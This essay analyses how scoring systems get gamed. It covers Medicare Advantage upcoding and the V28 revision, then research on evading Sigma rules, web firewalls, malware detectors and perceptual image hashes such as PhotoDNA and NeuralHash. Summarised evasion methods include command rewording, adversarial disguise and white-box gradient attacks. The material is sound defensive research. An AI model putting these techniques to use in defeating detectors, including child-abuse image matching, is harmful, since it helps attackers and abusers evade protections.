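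To check whether insurers' members differ from other people in ways that age, sex and Medicaid status don't capture, MedPAC added race and the original reason for joining Medicare, such as disability. Its estimates changed by less than one percentage point, and adding race made the difference slightly larger. MedPAC also cites studies that used other methods, including one that followed people who switched from traditional Medicare, and their estimates were slightly higher. Oseran and colleagues used laboratory data and medical records. After adjusting for age and sex, they found more diabetes in private plans, but no more obesity or chronic kidney disease. Insurers, however, report obesity 96% more often than it appears in traditional Medicare's records, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often.

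Those results make it hard to argue that private plans simply have sicker members. They don't show that the extra diagnoses are false, since a doctor in traditional Medicare can treat an obese patient for years without reporting obesity. Stronger evidence of gaming comes from doctors who joined corporate practices that specialise in patients in private Medicare plans. According to a working paper that MedPAC cites, their patients' scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. The patients did not use more care, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise.

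Insurers also find many diagnoses outside ordinary treatment. In a chart review, staff search medical records for conditions that the doctor's claim left out. In a health risk assessment, a clinician asks about a patient's health at a yearly check-up or a home visit, sometimes relying on what the patient remembers. MedPAC found nine million diagnosis groups in 2022 that appeared only in chart reviews, and these brought insurers about $24 billion the next year. Together, the two methods explained about half of the difference in scores. A serious illness that goes untreated all year is suspicious, but some of these patients may have a mild condition or may be getting too little care. The methods cost little compared with the payments, because the main expense is paying nurses and medical assistants to read records.

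Audits find outright errors, but Medicare has done few audits. Of 90 completed between 2011 and 2013, 71 found net overpayments, according to preliminary results obtained by reporters. In 2023 Medicare adopted a rule that would let it apply the error rate in a sample to many more of a plan's members. Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued over Medicare's refusal to adjust for the looser documentation in traditional Medicare, whose data are used to set the weights. A federal court struck down the rule in September 2025 because of how Medicare had justified and adopted it, without deciding whether Humana was right about the weights. The government gave notice of an appeal.

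### What the V28 revision changed

Medicare has had more success by changing the score itself. Between 2024 and 2026 it phased in a new version, V28, which removes diagnoses that private plans reported much more often than traditional Medicare did, or limits their weight in the score. For example, it removes angina, which is chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Private plans also reported uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare did and diabetes with complications far more often, so V28 gives all three grades of diabetes the same weight. Insurers can still gain by reporting diabetes, but they no longer gain more by reporting a more severe grade.

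This follows the general idea that a score should rely less on inputs that are easy to manipulate. The drawback is that some diabetics really do have costly complications, and the score no longer raises payments for those more severe cases.

Medicare calculated 2024 scores under both versions, and MedPAC estimates that private plans' scores would have been about 18% too high under the old version and 9% too high under V28. The revision also targeted inflated scores better than a flat cut does. It removed an average of 23 percentage points from organisations whose scores were more than 25% too high, and five points from those whose scores were 5% to 10% too high. The effect was still uneven. Three organisations whose scores were all just under 15% too high under the old version were 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% too high under V28.

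The comparison measures how V28 scores the diagnoses insurers were reporting in its first year of use, so it is weaker evidence of what they will report once they have adjusted to it. After an earlier revision began in 2014, scores grew faster than usual for a year, and MedPAC once expected the same to happen under V28. MedPAC now projects that scores will keep growing as they did under the old version, with no explicit allowance for insurers adapting, so the true figure for 2026 could be higher than 10%.

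Insurers have clearly adapted their prices. MedPAC estimates that their bids to provide standard benefits fell from 98% of what traditional Medicare would have spent in 2024 to 95% in 2026. Those lower bids kept rebates at a record level even though V28 had reduced the benchmarks. Plans may have become more efficient or accepted lower profits, so the lower bids don't show that they found new ways to upcode.

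There is much less evidence about AI coding tools. MedPAC reports that some plans and their suppliers appear to use AI to pick out the charts most likely to contain a profitable diagnosis. The documents it cites date from 2020, so the practice did not begin as a response to V28. MedPAC doesn't estimate how much money the tools bring in. They probably lower the manipulation cost, because an insurer that knows which charts to open pays for fewer hours of reading. The tools could also find submitted diagnoses that the charts don't support, but several lawsuits accuse insurers of using chart reviews only to add diagnoses.

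### The decision on chart reviews for 2027

Insurers can link a chart review to a particular visit or submit it without a link, in which case the government can't tell where the diagnosis came from. In its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, decided to stop counting diagnoses from unlinked reviews toward risk scores in 2027. It expects the change to save $6.84 billion that year.

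CMS searched for visits matching 88.8 million unlinked records that insurers submitted in 2023. For about 85% of the records, it found no reported visit by the same patient to the same billing provider within three days. That doesn't prove the diagnoses were false, because insurers may have failed to report the visits, though the rules already require them to.

Most commenters on the proposal opposed an exclusion with no exceptions. They argued that some genuine diagnoses are hard to tie to a visit for technical reasons, especially for small insurers. CMS made an exception for people who had a different private insurer the year before, because the new insurer may not have the details of earlier visits. It made no exception for people coming from traditional Medicare.

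One commenter warned that insurers could get around the rule by turning unlinked reviews into linked ones. CMS replied that it wanted trustworthy data, not a particular fall in scores. A link makes a false diagnosis riskier, because an auditor knows which visit to check. But linked chart reviews still count, and so do health risk assessments, which MedPAC has wanted to exclude since 2016.

CMS left the rest of the system mostly unchanged. It kept the cut at the 5.9% minimum, saying its own analysis had found that sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with MedPAC's figure of 9.3%. Some commenters had cited research suggesting that V28 had already closed much of the gap and that further reductions would underfund private plans. CMS also dropped a proposal to refit the weights to newer data because it wanted to give insurers more time to adjust to V28. Patil and Schmidt, writing for Georgetown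 University, note that the average payment increase grew from 0.09% in the January proposal to 2.48% in the final decision. Including expected growth in risk scores, the final increase is 4.98%.

### Would a learned score be harder to inflate?

V28 is still a statistical score. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg et al., 2026) presents a learned replacement called Franklin. Franklin uses the same three inputs as V28 (age, sex and diagnosis codes), so the two are unusually well suited to comparing statistical scores with learned models.

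Franklin learns which codes tend to occur together and represents each code as a list of 50 numbers, so that related conditions have similar lists. It then sorts the codes into 250 clusters and measures, for each patient, how closely any of their codes matches the centre of each cluster. A series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, predicts the patient's cost from these 250 measurements, age and sex. Franklin uses nearly all codes, including those for minor complaints such as urinary infections, while V28 ignores any code outside its 115 groups.

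Shenfeld and colleagues trained and tested Franklin on about 4.2 million people in traditional Medicare, using diagnoses from 2018 to predict costs in 2019. Their headline result is that Franklin explained 44% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, compared with 15% for V28. Using the logarithm reduces the influence of very expensive patients. In dollars, Franklin explained 12.1% of the variation and V28 explained 11.0%, and the average error fell only from $7,409 with V28 to $7,223 with Franklin. The researchers argue that a few extreme bills dominate any measure in dollars and that no model can predict most of them from diagnoses alone. That is reasonable, but Medicare pays in dollars, so "three times more accurate" overstates Franklin's advantage.

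Franklin's main advantage is with healthier people. About 47% of the patients had no diagnosis in any V28 group, so the current score could use only their age and sex, and it overestimated their costs by 46% on average. It was also almost useless for ranking these patients by cost. The correlation between predicted and actual rank was 0.08, compared with 0.59 for Franklin. An insurer that can identify the low-cost members of this group profits under the current score and would have less to gain under Franklin.

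Shenfeld and colleagues simulated that kind of selection and estimated savings of $750 million to $3.25 billion a year, which they describe as at best suggestive. The upper figure seems to contain an error, because they report that the overpayment per member falls from $510 to $427 but call this a reduction of $99 instead of $83. With $83, the upper figure would be about $2.7 billion.

The simulation did not let insurers change the diagnoses they report, so it did not test upcoding. The researchers argue that Franklin's design would make it harder for insurers to know which diagnoses to add, because the effect of one code depends on the patient's other codes and can even be negative. Shenfeld was more cautious in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. He said that Franklin is not totally immune to gaming and called an arms race between Medicare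 and insurers "a real concern, especially in the age of AI".

Complexity might not protect Franklin for long. Shenfeld and colleagues built it with standard open-source tools and kept its computing needs modest, partly so that insurers could run it too. An insurer with a copy could try thousands of possible codes on each member's file and have its chart reviewers look for the ones that raise the prediction most. This white-box attack wouldn't require the insurer to understand why a code raises the prediction.

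Franklin would also give insurers more inputs to manipulate. A minor code that is worth nothing under V28 might be worth something under Franklin, and auditors would have to check far more codes. Insurers might also gain by leaving out a diagnosis, because some diagnoses could lower the payment under Franklin. Under the current score an extra diagnosis can never reduce a payment, so insurers have no reason to hide one. An audit that checks whether the medical record supports each reported diagnosis would not detect an omission.

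A learned model also doesn't fix the problem of incomplete records in traditional Medicare. Franklin learned from the same kind of data as the current score, so it too would attribute the costs of unrecorded illness to other features of the patient. An insurer that recorded every illness could still be overpaid. But a diagnosis that fits badly with the rest of a patient's file might add less under Franklin than under a fixed weight, which could discourage crude upcoding. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because Shenfeld and colleagues tested Franklin only on records from traditional Medicare, where most doctors earned nothing extra by reporting more diagnoses.

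### Inferring illness from other data

Medicare could also rely less heavily on reported diagnoses. It plans to use AI-inferred risk scores in LEAD, a programme for accountable care organisations due to start in January 2027. These organisations are groups of doctors and hospitals that take responsibility for the cost of traditional Medicare patients and share in any savings. An inferred score estimates how ill a patient is from evidence such as prescriptions, tests and past treatment, so adding a diagnosis to the file should raise the score less.

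The economist Matthew Fiedler has objected that scoring people by their use of care would distort that care. If a hospital stay raises next year's payment, an organisation loses money by keeping a patient healthy at home. If a prescription raises it, doctors have a reason to prescribe. Shenfeld and colleagues give a similar warning about adding prescriptions and past treatment to Franklin. These inputs are harder to fake than a diagnosis because somebody has to provide the service, but that also makes gaming them more harmful. An unnecessary code mostly wastes public money, while an unnecessary drug or procedure can injure the patient, as with the balloon pumps that hospitals may have used to move people up the transplant list.

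The size of this effect would depend on how much a service costs and how much it adds to the score. Few organisations would order a $5,000 procedure just for the score if it increased later payments by $500. A cheap blood test or a month of generic pills might be worth ordering even for a small increase. With a learned score, the increases would differ for every patient, so its designers would have to search for profitable combinations much as an insurer would.

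V28 is the only one of these changes that has been tested on organisations whose payments depend on it, and the published evidence covers only its first year. Franklin doesn't yet set anyone's payments, and LEAD hasn't begun. LEAD will also be an easier test than Medicare Advantage. MedPAC notes that accountable care organisations cannot use chart reviews to add diagnoses, and that Medicare already limits how fast their patients' scores can grow. An inferred score that resists gaming in LEAD could still fail in Medicare Advantage, where insurers can use chart reviews and have more freedom to raise scores.

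## Are hand-written security rules easier to evade than learned detectors?

Nobody yet knows whether Franklin would be harder to game than Medicare's current score, but security researchers can test the equivalent question directly. They can install a firewall or build a virus scanner like the ones companies use, attack it thousands of times without harming anybody, then replace its hand-written parts with trained ones and attack it again. Because they can also check that a disguised attack still works, evasion (gaming a detector so that it misses what it should catch) is easier to recognise than gaming by a borrower or a hospital.

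In the closest comparison so far, training a detector raised the share of attacks it caught but did not reliably stop disguised attacks from getting past it. Most of the resistance to disguise came from also training the detector on disguised attacks.

### How rules recognise an attack

Companies collect records of what happens on their computers, such as a program starting or a user logging in. A large network can produce millions or billions of records a day, so experts write rules to pick out the suspicious ones. Many of these rules come from Sigma, a public collection with hundreds of contributors. A typical Sigma rule lists words or phrases to look for in a record. For example, a rule might flag a command that runs the Windows task scheduling program with the option to create a new task, unless the computer's own system account ran it.

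As *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) explains, a Sigma rule applies to one record at a time, so it cannot add up several mildly suspicious commands the way a bank adds up a customer's same-day deposits. Exceptions like the one for the system account reduce false alarms, but they tend to accumulate. An attacker whose command fits an exception can get past that rule without any other disguise.

Website firewalls often combine many rules into a score. ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, checks incoming requests against the Core Rule Set, a public collection that firewalls from Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare also use. Each rule describes a pattern of text that often appears in attacks. Experts have assigned each rule a severity level, which is worth 5 points for "critical", 4 for "error", 3 for "warning" and 2 for "notice". The firewall adds up the points for every rule that a request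 matches and blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold. This works like Ana's points table, except that a high score leads to rejection.

Suppose the threshold is 7. A request that matches one critical rule and one warning rule scores 8, and the firewall blocks it. If the attacker rewrites the request so that it no longer matches the critical rule, the request scores 3 and gets through. The website's owner could lower the threshold to 2, but then the firewall would also block every innocent request that matches a single warning rule.

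### Five ways to reword a command

Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, tried to evade all 292 Sigma rules that covered the start of Windows programs in February 2021. For each rule, they first tried to run a malicious command on a test computer and confirm that the rule flagged it. They then looked for another way to write the command that had exactly the same effect but avoided the rule without triggering any new ones.

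They fully evaded 110 of the rules, or 38%. They partly evaded another 19, getting around at least one of the alternative patterns in each rule but not all of them. Five kinds of change were enough: inserting characters that the computer ignores, substituting an equivalent symbol or option name, leaving out unnecessary characters, reordering the options, and writing a value in a different notation. None of these changes alters what the command does, so an attacker gives up very little by making them.

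The true share of evadable rules may be higher. For another 51 rules, Uetz and colleagues suspected but could not confirm an evasion, because they lacked the software involved or the analysis would have taken too long. However, they could read every rule before trying to evade it. Attackers can also read a public collection, but usually not the rules that a company writes for itself. The snapshot is also old. It contained 707 rules of all kinds, while Uetz later put the collection at about 3,000 in slides also titled *You Cannot Escape Me*.

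Experts could extend a rule to cover each rewording they discover, but Uetz and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate every variation and that a rule covering them all would be too complex to run. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) proposes that language models do part of this work by writing variants of an existing rule to cover other techniques an attacker could switch to on the same network.

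An attacker who moves quickly may not need to reword an attack, because there may be no rule against it yet. Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, examined 45 software vulnerabilities, most of them in web applications and similar systems. Eight never received a rule in the three collections they checked. For 33 of the other 37, attack code was public before the first rule, by a median of 22 days. Their program, Encore, shortens the delay by automatically converting published attack code into rules. Its rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 vulnerabilities, but the rules matched the attack itself for only 12 of those. For the other 31, they matched a request to the vulnerable part of the website, which an innocent visitor could also make.

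### AMIDES and a second round of evasions

Uetz and colleagues also built a learned model, AMIDES, to catch commands that evade the rules. It splits each command into words, gives rarer words more weight, and checks whether the result is more like the search terms in the Sigma rules or harmless commands from the company's own network. The rules serve as its examples of attacks, so the company doesn't have to collect real ones. AMIDES runs alongside the rules, so the company keeps all its existing alerts.

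The researchers trained AMIDES on two weeks of records from an organisation with more than 50,000 users. They tested it on the next two weeks of records and on 512 evasions they had written by hand. AMIDES caught 358 of the evasions, or 70%, and raised no false alerts on 74 million harmless records. With a lower alert threshold, it caught 75%, but about nine in ten alerts were false.

Other networks would probably be harder for AMIDES. The harmless records came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related programs such as document viewers, with only 266 different program names in four weeks. System administrators and software developers run far more commands that resemble attacks. The evasions were also relatively easy for AMIDES to detect, because Uetz and colleagues designed them to get around the rules. For example, some relied on inserted quotation marks, which AMIDES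 removes before it compares words. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to fool AMIDES by padding a command with words that are common in harmless ones, but they did not test this. AMIDES also caught fewer evasions when some had slipped into its supposedly harmless training data, a form of data poisoning that hand-written rules are not exposed to.

A later study, *Catch Me If You Can* (Shoaib, Muthusamy and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the 70% figure but found a much lower detection rate for a new set of evasions. It introduced SPECTRA, a program that generates evasions automatically. Uetz and colleagues mostly disguised the words of a command, whereas SPECTRA can achieve the same effect with a different Windows tool. SPECTRA evaded 72.9% of the Sigma rules that detect program starts, compared with 37.6% for the older evasions. At a setting that produced no false alerts,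 an evasion detector that appears to be AMIDES caught 69.9% of the older evasions but only 22.7% of SPECTRA's.

That drop makes sense, because AMIDES relies on the words that a command shares with the rules, and a command that uses a different tool may share few of them. Shoaib and colleagues also ran the evasions through de-obfuscators, which are programs that undo common disguises. The programs reversed 78.1% of the older evasions but only 4.5% of the new ones. A company might therefore have caught many of the older evasions by cleaning up each command before applying the rules, without using a learned model.

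### The same firewall rules with trained weights

AMIDES adds a learned model to a set of rules, so its results cannot show what happens when training replaces human judgement. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing this by changing only how ModSecurity weighs its rules. It used the 62 rules against SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters part of a database command into a web form and a badly written website runs it.

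Each request becomes 62 yes-or-no answers, one for whether each rule matches. The original firewall adds up the severity points of the matching rules. The trained versions are fitted to thousands of attacks and legitimate requests. One is a linear model, a statistical score that also adds up a weight for each matching rule. Another is a random forest, a learned model that combines many decision trees and can take account of which rules match together.

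Floris and colleagues disguised the attacks with an automatic tool called WAF-A-MoLE. It makes random changes that don't affect what an attack does, such as altering capital letters, spacing or comments, or adding a condition that is always true. It keeps the changes that lower the firewall's score and repeats the process for up to 2,000 queries. This is a black-box attack, but it gives the attacker more information than usual, since a real firewall would normally reveal only whether it had blocked a request, not the score. The tool attacked each version of the firewall separately, so the disguises were tailored to each one.

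The table shows the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of attacks the firewall catches when it wrongly flags one in a hundred legitimate requests. All 62 rules were active.

| How the firewall weighs its rules | First dataset, original attacks | First dataset, disguised attacks | Second dataset, original attacks | Second dataset, disguised attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
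| Weights set by hand | 61.0% | 39.1% | 75.7% | 30.9% |
| Trained linear model | 86.8% | 64.0% | 99.4% | 69.9% |
| Trained random forest | 87.0% | 64.3% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| Linear model also trained on disguised attacks | 85.3% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| Random forest also trained on disguised attacks | 87.2% | 84.9% | 99.7% | 95.1% |

In the first dataset, training the linear model's weights instead of setting them by hand raised detection of the original attacks by 26 percentage points. But disguising the attacks lowered the trained model's detection rate by 23 points, about as much as the 22 points lost with hand-set weights. The random forest did no better. Adding disguised attacks to the training data, known as adversarial training, cut the linear model's drop in detection to about three points and barely affected its detection of the original attacks.

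Ordinary training helped more in the second dataset, whose legitimate requests come from real traffic instead of an artificial generator. The linear model lost 30 points and the random forest only 12, compared with 45 for the hand-set weights. The 45-point figure is doubtful because it relies on the paper's results table, where the hand-set weights detect 30.9% of disguised attacks, while the text gives around 58%. If the text is right, those weights lost only about 18 points, fewer than the trained linear model.

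Activating all 62 rules also puts the hand-set weights at a disadvantage. The Core Rule Set has four "paranoia levels", each of which adds rules to the one before. The extra rules cause false alarms, and training can reduce their weights or even make them negative, while the hand-set severity points stay fixed. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study by the same group that did not test disguised attacks, shows the effect clearly. With every rule active, the hand-set weights caught 68.6% of attacks and the trained ones about 99%. At the default level, which has the fewest rules, both caught 92.5%.

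The gap between hand-set and trained weights under attack is also smaller at the default level. In the second dataset of Floris and colleagues, this level detected 92.8% of the original attacks with either kind of weights. When the attacks were disguised, detection fell to 59.5% with hand-set weights and 69.9% with the trained linear model, a difference of about ten points, compared with 39 in the table.

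Floris and colleagues looked at the linear model's weights to see why adversarial training worked. Ordinary training had put most of the weight on rules that WAF-A-MoLE could avoid, and more than a third of all rules matched less often after the tool had disguised an attack. Adversarial training moved weight to rules that the tool could not avoid, and to rules that matched only because of changes the tool had made.

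The first of those shifts should also help against other attackers, if attacks cannot work without those patterns. The second may help only against WAF-A-MoLE, because another tool would leave different traces. Floris and colleagues trained and tested with the same tool, so the 82.6% in the first dataset measures resistance to a tool the models were trained against. They also note that the retrained models remain vulnerable to attacks disguised in new ways.

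SecSVM, a different defence, needs no disguised attacks. It is a linear model that caps the weight of each rule. If one rule contributes 8 of an attack's 10 points, avoiding that rule removes 8 points, but if five rules contribute 2 points each, avoiding one removes only 2. More generally, an attacker who changes the results of k rules can lower a linear score by at most k times the largest weight, so a smaller maximum weight forces the attacker to change more results.

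On the second dataset, SecSVM fell from 99.5% to 98.3% without any training on disguised attacks, which was better than the adversarially trained models in the table. On the first, it fell from 82.6% to 58.7%, about as large a drop as the others had. With only the first two paranoia levels active, it lost four points on that dataset. Capping the weights can therefore work very well, but how well depends on the traffic and on which rules are active. It protects less when a single rewording stops many rules from matching.

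All these versions allow a high rate of false alarms. A 1% rate on the harmless records in the AMIDES test would have produced about 744,000 false alerts in two weeks. The versions also share the same 62 hand-written inputs. If an attack matches none of the rules, all 62 inputs are "no", as they are for many harmless requests, so the model can't distinguish the attack from those requests, whatever its weights.

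### Malware detectors that learn from raw files

A detector that learns from raw data does not need experts to describe what an attack looks like. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 learned detectors of Windows malware, all trained on the same set of about 600,000 files. One used decision trees and hand-designed features, such as the functions a program imports and how its file is organised. The others were neural networks that received the file's raw bytes, in one case arranged as a picture.

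The researchers attacked the detectors by overwriting parts of a malicious file that Windows doesn't need to run it, or by adding content, often copied from harmless programs. The malware still worked afterwards. As with the firewall, an automatic search kept the changes that lowered the detector's score, using up to 500 queries per file.

Ponte and colleagues calculated the benchmark's robustness score by plotting the share of malware that each detector caught against the number of bytes the attacker had changed, then measuring the area under that curve on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector that caught everything however much the attacker changed would score 1. Some attacks added megabytes, so the score mostly reflects resistance to large additions. The next table shows it beside each detector's F1 score on unaltered files, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed malware and false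 alarms.

| Detector | What it learns from | Accuracy on unaltered files | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision trees | Features designed by people | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | Raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | Raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | Raw bytes arranged as a picture | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Accuracy on unaltered files barely predicts these differences. MalConv is as accurate as the decision trees on those files but does far worse under attack. Ponte and colleagues conclude that human knowledge about how Windows programs work is still very useful, both against attackers and as malware changes over the years.

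BBDnn doesn't fit that conclusion well, because it learns from raw bytes and is nearly as robust as the trees. One possible reason is that it takes in only about 100 kilobytes of each file, while MalConv takes in two megabytes, so much of what an attacker adds may never reach BBDnn. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation. If it is correct, an attacker might do better by placing the added content elsewhere in the file.

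The benchmark also includes versions of the neural networks with a mathematical guarantee that sufficiently small changes to a file cannot alter the decision. All six such versions of BBDnn were less robust than the original, scoring between 0.45 and 0.62. They were too slow to attack directly, so the researchers tested them only on files optimised against other detectors, which should have been an easier test. The guarantee evidently does little here because it covers only small changes and an attacker can add megabytes to a file.

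As in the firewall experiments, a detector's performance on ordinary attacks is a poor predictor of its performance on disguised ones. The benchmark shows large differences among learned models, but it does not show whether any of them is easier to evade than a set of rules, because it includes no hand-written signatures and no detector trained on disguised malware.

### Scanners that use both

Commercial virus scanners generally combine rules with learned models. Vendors keep the details secret, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built an open imitation called OBELISK in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026). Its first stage compares a file with hand-written signatures (byte patterns from known malware) and with a list of known harmless files. Its second stage applies decision trees to the file without running it. Its third stage runs the file in an emulator, a simulated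 computer, and uses a neural network to analyse the file's behaviour.

The researchers kept only the 236 signatures that raised no false alarms on the training files. About a fifth of the training files could be classified using these signatures and the list of harmless files, which left the rest for the learned models to classify.

Ponte and colleagues then attacked OBELISK with differing amounts of inside knowledge, from nothing about its parts to copies of both the signatures and the decision trees. Better-informed attackers evaded it more successfully. Real attackers can often extract the signatures and trees, because vendors often install both on customers' computers.

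The signatures also partly protected the learned model behind them. Attackers tried to fool the decision trees by adding content from harmless programs, but some of that content happened to match a signature, so the first stage caught the file. An attacker with a copy of the signatures could choose content that matched none of them.

The emulator takes several seconds to run a file, while the decision trees take a fraction of a second, so designers have a reason to send it fewer files. In OBELISK's standard version, a file that the trees classify as harmless still goes to the third stage. In the faster versions, the trees can clear a file if its estimated probability of being malware is below a threshold, and only uncertain cases go further. An attacker who pushes the probability below the threshold avoids the third stage.

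Ponte and colleagues found that this saving made the system easier to evade, and that training the later stages on fewer files made evasion easier still. They did not attack the third stage, the behavioural analysis, because they knew of no stable public tools for doing so. Their experiments therefore show what an attacker gains by avoiding that stage, but not how hard it would be to deceive.

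## Do hand-designed and learned image-matching functions fail in the same way?

Hand-designed and learned image-matching functions both miss altered copies and match unrelated pictures, and attackers can cause both failures on purpose with much the same methods. Online platforms use these functions to find known images of child sexual abuse, comparing each file with a list much as a virus scanner does for known malware. Signatures that look for exact bytes, as OBELISK's did, would miss a resized or recompressed photo because nearly all of its bytes change, so platforms use a more tolerant comparison called perceptual hashing. Engineers designed the older hashing functions by hand, while Apple trained a newer one.

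### How a picture becomes a short code

A perceptual hash function reduces an image to a short code, or hash, so that similar images get similar codes. A very crude one might divide a photo into quarters and write 1 for each quarter brighter than the photo's average and 0 for the others.

| Photo | Brightness of the quarters | Average | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photo on the list | 200, 90, 120, 40 | 112.5 | 1010 |
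| Brighter copy | 210, 100, 130, 50 | 122.5 | 1010 |
| Copy with a caption in the third quarter | 200, 90, 105, 40 | 108.75 | 1000 |
| Unrelated photo | 180, 60, 150, 30 | 105 | 1010 |

The brighter copy has the same code as the original, so the platform finds it. The captioned copy's code differs by one digit, so the platform misses it if it requires identical codes. Allowing a one-digit difference would catch this copy but also flag more unrelated photos. The unrelated photo in the last row is a false match at either setting.

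Real functions use much longer codes. People designed every step of two of these functions, PhotoDNA and PDQ. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and more than 150 organisations use it. It divides the image into a grid, measures how brightness changes within each part, and produces 144 numbers, or 1,152 bits. Facebook (now Meta) published PDQ in 2019. It measures broad patterns of light and dark across the whole image and produces 256 bits.

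Apple introduced NeuralHash in 2021 to check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service. According to *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021), a neural network with 1.8 million adjustable values turns the image into 128 numbers, and a further step reduces these to 96 bits. Apple trained the network to give close outputs for two versions of the same picture and more distant outputs for different pictures, without specifying which features of a picture to measure.

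### Why the early studies disagreed

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) used a black-box attack to alter images so that they kept their content but no longer matched their originals. The attack succeeded on more than 99.9% of images against five hand-designed functions, including PDQ. They did not test PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. A platform could respond by tolerating larger differences between codes, but they estimated that doing this enough to make the attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day.

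*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It also used black-box attacks, testing PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 images. The best untargeted attack, which only has to move an image's hash away from the original, succeeded on 92% of images for PhotoDNA, 28% for NeuralHash and 1% for PDQ. Targeted attacks, which have to bring an image's hash close to a chosen one, never succeeded.

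Jain and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom than Madden and colleagues did. They assumed unlimited queries and let the change to an image grow until the attack succeeded. Madden and colleagues stopped after about 5,000 queries, rejected images that had changed too much, and counted an untargeted attack as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the hash's bits. They report that an earlier attack on PDQ succeeded on 73% of images with a similar limit on distortion, but with up to eight million queries. For PDQ, then, much of the disagreement is about how many queries an attacker can make.

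A limit of 5,000 queries is reasonable for some attackers but too low for others. Madden and colleagues chose it partly because their copies of the software were slow. If the function runs on users' phones, as Apple planned, an attacker can query it as often as the phone allows without the platform noticing. If it runs only on the platform's servers, the attacker may see only whether the platform removed the image.

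The 92% for PhotoDNA may also be too high. Madden and colleagues counted changed bits, but PhotoDNA hashes are normally compared by the distance between their numbers. When one of those numbers rises from 127 to 128, all eight of its bits change, even though the number has increased by only one. Still, the two hand-designed functions had the highest and lowest success rates, with the learned function, NeuralHash, in between, so the results show no consistent difference between hand-designed and learned functions.

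### Why gradient methods work on PhotoDNA

Madden and colleagues left out white-box attacks because companies usually keep their designs secret. But Struppek and colleagues had already extracted Apple's NeuralHash from a Mac in 2021. With full knowledge of the network, they forced false matches for about 90% of 10,000 images, using the hashes of dog photos as a harmless substitute for a list of illegal images.

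Attacks like this rely on gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, so the attacker can calculate a useful change to the whole image instead of guessing. Neural networks are an obvious target because training requires them to have gradients, so researchers expected hand-designed functions to be harder to attack. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, call NeuralHash "inherently susceptible" to such attacks and write that attacking functions without learning requires a more complex method.

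However, their results show only a small difference. In tests on 50 images, they made every image escape detection by PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and pHash, an older hand-designed function. They also forced false matches in all 50 trials for each hand-designed function and in 46 to 49 for NeuralHash, depending on how they measured visible changes. NeuralHash was slightly harder to force into a false match but the easiest to escape. Escaping it took about 19 rounds of adjustment on average, compared with 70 to 138 for the others.

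The attacks behind those success rates had no fixed limit on how much they could change an image, and the changes were larger for PDQ than for the other functions. Producing a false match for PhotoDNA took half an hour on an ordinary processor, compared with four hours on a graphics processor in earlier work. The faster attack changed the image more than twice as much by one measure, so picture quality was worse.

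PhotoDNA became even easier to attack in March 2026. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) published the first mathematical description of a function that gave the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They call it Alleged PhotoDNA because Microsoft has never published the original. They used the description to make images escape detection and to make unrelated images match, with success rates at or near 100%. The attacks took seconds or minutes on a laptop and also worked on PhotoDNA itself.

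Deryck and colleagues found that PhotoDNA's function is differentiable, so it has gradients, and piecewise linear. This means that for small changes, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Ana's bank used such a sum in its regression, where every euro off her card balance helped her a little, whereas small changes earned her no points under the points table. In this respect PhotoDNA is more like the regression than the table, even though people wrote all of it.

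Both kinds of function are vulnerable largely because of the job they do. A perceptual hash must give near-copies similar codes, so its output has to change gradually as the image changes. Jain and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect evasion before anyone had described PhotoDNA's mathematics. A cryptographic hash, the kind used to check that a file is intact, avoids the problem because altering a single pixel changes the whole code, but for the same reason it can't recognise a resized photo. Designers can get a function that changes gradually by training a neural network or by using hand-written rules that average and subtract brightness values, and an attacker who has the design can exploit either kind.

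### False matches between ordinary photographs

False matches can occur without an attacker. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for pairs of different, unmanipulated photos that NeuralHash or PhotoDNA would match.

If NeuralHash spread images evenly over its 2^96 possible codes, the first false match should appear after about 2^48 images, or 280 trillion. This is far below the number of codes because each new image can match any of the earlier ones, just as a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. Among photos of celebrities' faces, the first false match appeared after about 2^16 images, or roughly 70,000.

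PhotoDNA almost never gives different photos identical codes, so the researchers counted pairs whose codes were closer than a set distance. Microsoft hasn't disclosed the distance it uses. The researchers tried 150 and 175, the ends of a range that earlier research had recommended.

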